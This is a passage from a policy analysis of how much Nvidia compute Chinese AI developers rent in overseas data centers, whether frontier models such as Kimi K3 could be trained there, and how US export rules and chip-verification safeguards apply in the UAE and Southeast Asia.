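| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
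| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties" and estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, a way of adding up quantities when each one is known only as a range.

The analyst first gives each project a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range is narrow because its chip count is confirmed. ByteDance and Oracle's cluster in Johor affects the result most. Other ranges cover Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia where tender documents and press reports suggest there are Chinese customers. A computer then picks a random value from each range, adds the values up and repeats this many times. The median is the middle total, and the spread of the totals gives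 the overall range.

The simulation also multiplies the total for known projects to allow for undiscovered ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one round puts Johor at 400,000, all other known projects at 300,000 and the multiplier at 1.5. That round gives 1.05 million, a third of it from clusters without direct evidence. The multiplier's range is a judgment, because no audit has compared the rentals that reporters found with the rentals that existed.

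A multiplier is reasonable because journalists don't find everything, but it magnifies any mistake about a known project. With a multiplier of 1.5, overstating Johor by 200,000 chips adds 300,000 chips to the total. The multiplier also assumes that undiscovered rentals grow in proportion to discovered ones. Big clusters are much easier to discover than small ones, so finding another 100,000 chips in Johor is little evidence of how many start-ups are renting fifty at a time.

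One news story can change such an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's separate simulation of smuggling in 2025 gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents, which rose to 312,000 when ChinaTalk added a scheme that prosecutors had described, by employees of the server maker Supermicro. The rental estimate predates the reports of Tencent's Oracle deal and the Nscale agreements. Those deals would raise the total unless ChinaTalk's ranges and multiplier already allowed for that capacity, and there is no way to know whether they did.

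### King's two bounds

A month later, King (2026) took a simpler approach in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* and set a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, covers what reporters and analysts have found Chinese companies renting. It also serves as a best guess, because King thinks the true amount is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

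This lower bound isn't a strict minimum, though. Reports about Malaysia mix chips that customers already use with chips that operators plan to install, and King looks at both. If an operator finishes a cluster a year late, or never finishes it, the real amount would be below the bound.

The upper bound starts from Epoch AI's estimate that chip designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 through 2025. King removes sales to China and to companies that don't run cloud services, leaving about 16 million, which belong to Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and a mixed group of other buyers. King then subtracts the compute that those clouds devote to American frontier developers, leaving 11 million. After sorting through the mixed group, King estimates that companies could rent about 9 million commercially.

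The calculation subtracts some chips that Chinese firms can't be using, but it doesn't measure what Chinese firms rent. The remainder includes chips rented by banks, universities, drug companies and thousands of software firms. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so removing the frontier developers still leaves a lot of ordinary business use in the total. Chinese companies could account for all 9 million only if no other customers rented any of the remaining chips.

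Renting nine million H100-equivalents would cost Chinese firms about $50 billion a year, around twelve times what Tencent planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027. This uses the lowest price implied by Tencent's Oracle deal, $5,600 a year per H100-equivalent, which assumes that every chip is a Blackwell. That much computing power would also be five times what OpenAI could use at the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' complaints about a shortage.

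Chinese firms could also afford to rent one million H100-equivalents, which would cost between $6 billion and $14 billion a year, depending on which chips Oracle is supplying. Tencent and Alibaba together planned to spend more than $8 billion on Nvidia hardware in 2027, and that excludes ByteDance, which seems to rent the most. Part of the planned spending was for buying chips, so it doesn't confirm the estimate.

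### What the demand-side check adds

ChinaTalk also had a second analyst, who had not seen the first analyst's figures, estimate China's compute from the work it is used for. This demand-side estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the same as the supply-side total.

The calculation begins with the chips needed to run models for users. Chatbots, business software, recommendations, surveillance and similar services would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Real systems have quiet hours and spare capacity, so the analyst assumed that deployed chips are in use 55 percent of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000.

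The analyst estimated training separately, starting with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed using to train its V3 model and adding half in case the company had understated the figure. Applying similar figures to the other Chinese developers and their experiments gives about 298 million H100-hours a year. That takes about 128,000 chips if training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization. Serving and training together need at least 558,000 chips.

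The last step affects the result most. The analyst assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because the others are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million chips. Assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million, and 10 percent would give 5.6 million. The agreement with the supply-side count therefore depends on a percentage that the analyst took from conversations and common estimates.

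Even if 2.8 million were right, the check would be weak evidence about rentals, because it starts from workloads, which a company can run on its own chips or on somebody else's. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China is about 1.8 million, more than three times the 558,000 that the workloads strictly require. Rentals would need to supply only about 100,000 H100-equivalents at 30 percent use, but 3.8 million at 10 percent. The assumption about idle chips also fits rented ones badly, since few companies would pay by the year for chips and leave four out of five unused.

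King's estimate is not an independent check on ChinaTalk's supply-side figure either. King knew of ChinaTalk's result, and both estimates rely on press reports about many of the same companies, as well as Epoch AI's sales data and its method for converting chips. If the reports about Johor are wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The table of deals above has the same weakness. The demand-side check uses mostly different evidence, but it is too imprecise to confirm or rule out a million rented chips.

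A total of roughly 500,000 to 1.5 million chips fits the evidence. If the total were only 100,000, the reports about Johor and several other deals would have to be nearly all false, while several million chips would require far more money than the known budgets suggest. It is much less certain how many of the chips were running on any given day.

### Chips inside China

The percentage by which a million rented H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power depends on how much it has at home. By ChinaTalk's figures, the increase is 56 percent. King says it would be at least 80 percent, which implies that China had no more than about 1.3 million H100-equivalents of its own. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests a domestic total closer to two million, but even then the rented chips would be a large addition.

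The rented chips are also better, on average. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy the export rules, but that these amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20's fast memory makes it more useful for answering users' questions than that figure suggests, but for training, ByteDance would much prefer a data hall of Blackwells in Johor.

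Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly ByteDance's, holds 123,000 H100-equivalents on Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 for Huawei's own site in the same region. The Johor campus has nearly five times the compute of the Ulanqab campus with about twice the electrical power. It cost roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $68,000 in Ulanqab. A Chinese company that rents abroad therefore gets chips it can't buy and probably pays less for the same amount of compute.

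China has enough data center buildings and electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in the country, about 50 times the capacity of the Johor campus. They also found that published estimates of that capacity differed by a factor of 15, even though satellites can photograph the buildings.

Legal imports could replace some of the rentals, but King notes that American licenses for the H200 reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 chips. The H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as the H100, so ByteDance's expected cluster in Johor would be equivalent to more than eight times that many H200s.

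### Renting inside the United States

Nearly all the known deals, including those with American providers such as Oracle, are for chips outside the United States. Almost nothing is known about how much computing power Chinese firms rent inside the country. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. King is not aware of any provider that gives the figure to the US government.

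There are a few hints that Chinese firms rent some computing power abroad. ChinaTalk found enough evidence in tender documents and other reports to include a range for American data centers in its simulation. It also heard many accounts of Chinese customers persistently asking smaller cloud companies for capacity, but not how many of those companies agreed. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though this count doesn't show how much they got.

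Cloud companies based in the United States hold about 16 million H100-equivalents across their data centers worldwide, so even a small share would be important. If Chinese customers rented 1 percent of that capacity through ordinary accounts that journalists have not reported, they would have 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani and Tencent's at Datasection combined.

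There are also reasons to expect a modest figure. A Chinese company that wants 50,000 linked chips would face a greater risk of surveillance and have trouble keeping the contract quiet. But a developer that needs 200 chips for a month can rent them by the hour, possibly through a reseller, and thousands of such customers could together rent a large amount without any one deal being worth reporting.

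### Records that would settle the amount

Cloud companies' billing systems already contain most of the data needed to measure how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. A useful filing would list every customer whose ultimate parent is based in China, along with the model and location of the chips, the number reserved and the hours used. The total hours would show actual use, and the total reservations would show available capacity. Press reports usually mix the two, and often include chips that the operator has not yet installed.

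ChinaTalk proposes putting the 2024 plan for customer checks into force, which would cover the American clouds. For foreign operators such as Aolani, it suggests requiring Nvidia to tell the government who uses the chips they buy. Nvidia may not know, particularly when the tenant is a company like Spring, whose name doesn't reveal its owner. Nscale's filings show that lenders often know who the large tenants are, because their loans depend on those tenants' payments.

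Customs records could set a better ceiling than King's. Epoch AI's database of chip imports estimates how many chips each country has received. Subtracting the chips in Malaysia that demonstrably serve American or local customers would leave the most that Chinese firms could be renting there. But chips don't always stay where they first arrive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. An analyst who assumes those servers are still in Johor would count them twice, once as rented there and once as smuggled into China. Inspectors would have to check serial numbers at the data centers to rule that out.

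License applications under the November rule should give BIS the names of some large tenants and the size of their clusters. The applications won't cover customers who stay below the rule's threshold or hide their ownership, and the public may never see the filings.

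## Whether a frontier model can be trained on rented chips overseas

A million rented chips would be much less useful to Chinese developers if they could use them only to answer users' questions. Latency, the delay in sending data from one place to another, does not prevent large-scale training when the whole run takes place inside one foreign data center, and Chinese companies have reportedly trained leading models that way. ChinaTalk's claim that Chinese firms probably could not use the rented chips for large-scale training "due to latency requirements" is therefore wrong for such runs.

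### What the developer has to arrange

The developer needs a single cluster of closely linked chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that developers have traditionally trained large models in one big data center because the chips have to keep exchanging results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent system in which pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from a huge body of text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip could exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others in its rack of 72, and 400 gigabits per second, about one thirty-sixth as much, with chips in other racks.

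A company that rents 6,144 chips spread across twenty buildings doesn't get the fast connections that chips in a single cluster have, so the total number of rented chips overstates what any one run can use. But developers can spread a run over several data centers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and newer methods greatly reduce the traffic between sites.

The cluster must also have enough memory. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. According to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explanation of how Moonshot trained the model, the weights take up 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits each. About 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold them, but training also produces tens of terabytes of intermediate results, so in practice it takes a thousand chips or more. Even INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia has more than a thousand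 chips.

Next, the developer has to get its training data to the site. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At four bytes per token, that is 62 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 14 hours. Video and images take up far more space.

The engineers can start and supervise the run over a network from Beijing, while the operator's technicians replace broken parts. A legally rented cluster is easier to maintain than a smuggled one, because an operator that bought its chips lawfully can ask Nvidia for help. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, which makes it unclear how many of them work in large groups.

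After pretraining Beam, its developer spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. This stage used about 10,500 chips and took more than twice as many chip-days as pretraining. Developers also run many experiments before pretraining, so they need a cluster for months even if the main run takes three weeks.

The developer can easily send the finished model home. K3's 5.56 terabytes would take about 75 minutes to transfer over the same 10-gigabit connection. The developer can then run the model on other chips. Moonshot reportedly serves K3 on Nvidia's H20s.

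### Why the distance to Johor matters little

Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Johor. Light in a fiber covers that distance in 22 milliseconds, so even if the cable is twice as long as the straight line, a round trip takes less than a tenth of a second.

Engineers in Beijing can control a training run in Johor without slowing it down, because all the chips in the run are in Johor and exchange results over links inside the data center. Only the engineers' commands, progress reports and occasional saved copies of the model have to cross the South China Sea. An engineer who types a command waits a tenth of a second longer for the answer. That would be a serious delay if chips in Johor had to wait for chips in Beijing at every step of training.

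ChinaTalk would be right about a company that tried to run its chips in China and rented chips in Malaysia as one cluster, because a 10-gigabit connection carries one-fortieth of what a single GB300 can send to other racks. ChinaTalk would also be right that nobody can use all million rented chips at once, but this is because they are split among many buildings and tenancies, and has little to do with their distance from China.

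The largest Chinese companies seem to have trained frontier models on rented chips overseas. According to a Financial Times report summarized by Tom's Hardware, Alibaba and ByteDance are increasingly training their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao models were trained at least partly on offshore Nvidia chips. Neither company has published records of those training runs.

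### Hard drives to Kuala Lumpur

Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it, Asia Times writes, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Journal found no apparent breach of the law. Malaysia's government began looking into the case within days, according to press coverage collected in the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*.

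Carrying the drives by plane could have been faster than sending the data over a network. One headline in the OECD's collection mentions petabytes of data, and a single petabyte would take more than nine days to send over a 10-gigabit connection, compared with about six hours for the flight.

If each server in the cluster had the usual eight chips, the engineers had about 2,400 chips. If those were H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they could have repeated the pretraining of Kimi K2, Moonshot's main model of 2025, in a little over five weeks. There is no public evidence of what the engineers trained or how good it was.

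Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that if you can't import chips, you can "export your data to train your model" and then import the model. He is well placed to know but also has an interest in saying so, since GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centers in Johor, and he sits on DayOne's board.

Exporting the data can be harder than Wojtaszek suggests. China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, restrict what companies may send abroad. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024 generally require a company to pass a government security assessment before it exports data the state classes as important, or personal information about more than a million people in a year. The threshold is 10,000 people for sensitive information, such as medical or financial records. A reader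 replying to ChinaTalk's article thought these restrictions were probably a bigger barrier to training abroad than latency, which seems right.

Data-export rules affect some kinds of training much more than others. Public web pages and computer code are fairly easy to take abroad, though web pages contain personal details too. Chat logs, shopping records and customers' documents are much harder, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have unusually large amounts of these. Any of these companies could pretrain a model in Johor on public text, bring the weights home and finish the training in China on its users' data. The last stage usually needs far fewer chips, so this gets around most of the problem. It works less well if the developer wants a long stage of reinforcement learning on real customers' work.

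### What the operator controls

Renting also gives a developer less control over its hardware and schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that customers may have to share capacity, wait in a queue, accept the operator's schedule and forgo system changes they would have made in their own data center. Insiders told the Wall Street Journal that renting Blackwells had been expensive and awkward. If a developer can't find enough chips in one place, it has to train a smaller model or run fewer experiments.

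But most of these problems come from renting part of a shared pool. They largely disappear when a company leases a whole cluster for years, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Tom's Hardware also accepts that a Chinese developer with enough rented systems could train without much trouble.

An operator can still end the lease or lose its license in the middle of a run. The developer would then lose the chips but not necessarily the work, because training software regularly saves a copy of the model and its training progress. If the developer keeps a recent copy in China, it can resume on another cluster, even one of a different size. Beam's developer changed the arrangement of its training chips several times during reinforcement learning without losing progress. The main difficulty would be finding thousands of other linked chips at short notice.

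### What three rented clusters could train

The table uses the formula for the size of a training run to give a rough estimate of how large a run each known cluster could support. It assumes that each tenant uses all its chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, and that a B200 equals 2.5 H100s. The lower figures are safer because many developers do much of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers.

| Cluster | B200s | FLOP, 16-bit | FLOP, 8-bit |
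|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Tencent at Datasection, Japan | 15,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| ByteDance at Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 |

American developers rarely publish the size of their biggest training runs, but power demand gives a rough indication. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts. The Johor campus that may house Oracle's chips for ByteDance has about 0.8 kilowatts of capacity per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100 megawatts would supply almost 50,000 Blackwells, which could do nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training. The largest runs have certainly grown since then.

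By this measure, the Aolani cluster would come fairly close to the largest runs of 2025 once complete. Tencent's would reach less than a third of that size. ByteDance's shared cluster with Oracle would far exceed it if SemiAnalysis's forecast was right and ByteDance could use all 250,000 chips for one run. The chips could then do 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

By these figures, Tan is roughly right that INF Tech's cluster is orders of magnitude too small to train a frontier model, if the comparison is with the largest American runs. In 90 days, the cluster could do about a twentieth of the 2025 figure, and a smaller fraction of today's.

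But Tan's conclusion is too strong for the models that Chinese developers have built. Training takes about six FLOP per token for every weight that the model uses on that token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so pretraining it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. INF Tech's chips could do that in 15 days. They would take about 20 days to supply as many H100-hours as DeepSeek reported for V3. Beam's pretraining would take them 59 days, or about six months with the reinforcement learning included. INF Tech therefore has enough chips to train such a model, though it may lack the data, the staff or the desire to do so.

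### Kimi K3 and the servers in Thailand

K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, is the most prominent model that American officials have linked to rented chips. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that K3 ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. But Moonshot's own technical report placed it slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

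Chiacu reports that on July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on X of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models." He also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3.

Some retellings omitted the word "likely". OODA Loop, for example, reports that Kratsios stated that Moonshot trained K3 at a data center in Thailand. Buying GB300s would have broken American export rules, but renting them in Thailand was legal at the time. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff began a review a few days later.

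Moonshot and the Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios offered no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's outputs, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the two release dates left enough time for this. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The dispute doesn't directly concern Thailand, since a company can distill a model on chips anywhere.

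Bloomberg then reported, according to a summary by The Next Web, that Moonshot trained K3 on about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Several sources called them H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and it would not say what the chips were. Their location is also unclear, because Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent chips abroad and lease them to customers in China. In a second account, a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company had access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia but did not say whether it rented or bought them.

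The Information's sources described a different cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. They said two Chinese firms had Blackwells in their own data centers, despite American export controls and Beijing's import restrictions. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across data centers. If this is true, K3 depended at least partly on chips that the firms should not have been able to buy, so it is a poor example of training on legally rented chips.

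Both accounts could be partly right. Moonshot might have pretrained K3 on Alibaba's chips and used Blackwells for reinforcement learning or experiments. OODA Loop cites three people who say the Nvidia chips used for K3 included Blackwells, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it.

Moonshot may not have needed the chips in Thailand. It has not disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on, but K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens as it did for K2, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand H200s could do that in four weeks, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could do it in a little over three months, so a modest rental could have been enough for pretraining.

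It is therefore well established that Moonshot built a model close to the American frontier, and quite likely that it used Nvidia chips, including some Blackwells. It plausibly had access to GB300s in Thailand, since a person familiar with the company described a Southeast Asian channel, but nobody has shown publicly that it trained K3 there.

### Training at home

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023. A developer that owns its chips in China doesn't have to rent from a foreign company or get permission to export data. But it can't legally replace those chips with Blackwells, and DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei's Ascends for R2 failed.

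American officials suspect that DeepSeek has since found another source of chips. In February 2026, a senior official said the company had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, which Chiacu describes as a possible breach of export controls. Grimm reports that unnamed sources had already alleged that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, and that Nvidia called the claim far-fetched. With smuggled chips in China, DeepSeek would not need to send its data abroad, but it would have to do without Nvidia's support.

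Chips rented inside China can also be extremely expensive. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers for a deal that Moonshot allegedly signed in August, after releasing K3. The papers cover 32 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million, which Bloomberg estimated was about 350 percent above the American rate. At eight chips per server, that is roughly $250,000 per chip, compared with $80,000 in Tencent's contract in Japan, although the two leases may differ in length. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no relationship with the servers' owner. If the documents are accurate, a company that could rent abroad would have a strong reason to do so.

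### How to tell where a model was trained

A model's weights don't reveal the country in which its developer trained it, but a technical report can help by naming the chips. Moonshot disclosed that it had trained K2 on a cluster of H800s (InfoQ, 2025). Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, so Moonshot probably trained K2 in a data center in China. Moonshot hasn't disclosed the type or number of chips it used to train K3. Its K3 report mentions tests on H200s and H20s, but these show only that Moonshot could use such chips for testing.

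A lease would be better evidence because it would name the tenant, the cluster and the dates. Investigators could also use the chips' serial numbers to trace who had bought them. Alibaba must know where its 20,000 chips are, and an operator in Thailand would know who had paid for its GB300s, or at least which company had signed the contract. But a lease would show only that the tenant had access to the chips, not that it had trained a model on them, since it might have used them to run a finished model for its customers.

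Investigators would need the developer's training logs, which record when each step ran and on which machines, to connect a cluster to a particular model. They could compare the logs with the data center's electricity records, since a large run keeps power use high for weeks and a crash shows up as a sudden drop. They could then repeat a short stretch of training from one of the model's saved copies and check whether it produced the next one. If the last saved copy matched the released weights, the logs would almost certainly be genuine. Moonshot has published no such records for K3, and the White House has not said what its claim about Thailand is based on.

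## How far Gulf and Southeast Asian hosts are outside American control

A data center in Johor or Abu Dhabi operates under the host country's law, and American officials can't enter it without permission. But the chips inside are nearly always American, and the company running them often is too. The US government used that dependence early in the Gulf, attaching conditions before most of the chips arrived. It had much the same power in Southeast Asia but mostly didn't use it until November 2026.

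### G42's break with China

G42 is the Abu Dhabi company that leads AI development in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and this worried American officials. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to phase out Chinese hardware, and in early 2024 its investment arm announced that it had sold its Chinese holdings, reportedly including a stake in ByteDance.

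Microsoft then agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the two companies gave both governments assurances about security. Outsiders can confirm a share sale much more easily than they can confirm that a company has ended informal ties with former partners, so American officials continued to ask for controls on the chips themselves.

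### The agreements of May 2025 and the first licenses

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it on ten square miles and operate it with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers." The UAE promised to take strict measures against diversion and to work jointly on customer checks.

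The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese company SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which will cost $30 billion. If it used about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as the Johor campus does, it would hold about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, 25 times the quota the diffusion framework would have given the whole country.

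Saudi Arabia signed its own AI agreements during the same trip. Its main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund backs.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Its Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing those requirements with the companies when it announced the licenses, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent and a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy."

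If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, each license covers about 87,500 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani. G42's license was therefore large enough for a serious training run, but its chips would need only roughly 70 megawatts, a small fraction of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

### License-free chips for approved buyers

BIS relaxed its rules for the UAE much further in July 2026. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets three kinds of buyer there receive advanced AI chips without a license. The first is the UAE government, including its armed forces but not state-owned companies or contractors. The rule also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies it covers are G42 and its cloud subsidiary,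 Core42.

Every other buyer in the UAE still needs a license. A company can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

G42 and Core42 will lose their status on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wants them to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but it did not explain what that requires. Moving their headquarters might be enough, or they might also need majority American ownership. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. If G42 becomes an American company, Washington will have authority over the company as well as its chips.

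The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the approved list. This could limit rentals strictly or hardly at all, depending on whether a customer who rents a chip counts as an end user. BIS's older opinions treated renting as a service, not an export, which suggests the customer might not count. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns that approval doesn't override BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and users. G42's status as an approved buyer therefore doesn't make a Chinese developer on the Entity List an acceptable customer.

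BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticized the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to the Trump family. This doesn't show that the investment influenced BIS. But BIS didn't explain why MGX deserved favorable treatment, so outsiders can't tell whether the firm had met any security standard.

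### What the safeguards can verify

G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment. Times of AI links the November 2025 license to a new compliance framework of this kind. BIS licenses are confidential, but under the published terms G42 must be able to show that its chips have stayed where they belong and that only permitted companies use them, and it must report to BIS.

Some of this is much easier to verify than the rest. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate several ways of checking a chip's location as highly effective. An inspector can visit and read serial numbers. An auditor can demand that the operator return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would be difficult if the chips were in Shenzhen.

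A cheaper method is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server nearby. Signals in fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most about 1,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometers away by cable. A reply from Beijing would take about 60 milliseconds. The check can run all the time without anyone entering the building, but only after the chip is installed.

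None of these methods identifies the customer, so a chip that a Chinese developer rents in Abu Dhabi would pass every location test. Avellar and Grunewald rate customer checks and audits of how much capacity a cloud provider gives each customer as only moderately effective, and comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business as even less effective. The safeguards therefore work better against smuggling than against a prohibited training run by a tenant.

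Even an on-site inspection can miss diverted servers. American prosecutors allege that people affiliated with Supermicro set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives against those it submitted in advance, and test whether the machines work.

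BIS has few people to do this, a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem. BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE, but that officer will depend heavily on the companies' own records because eight American companies and G42 are all importing chips without individual licenses.

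### What was running after the Iran war

Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

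Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that the work was progressing as planned.

The builders still expected to put the first gigawatt on the original site, with extra protection. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026. On November 17, a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described them as due that year. The most prominent Gulf project was therefore still mostly a plan while ByteDance and other Chinese firms were already renting large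 clusters in Johor.

Once complete, those 200 megawatts could power about 250,000 H100-equivalents. In 90 days of 16-bit training, these could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly double the largest runs in 2025. Spreading the later buildings around the country would make it harder to use all 5 gigawatts for one run, but a single gigawatt is far more than most developers can use.

Electricity supply may slow the rest of the campus. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

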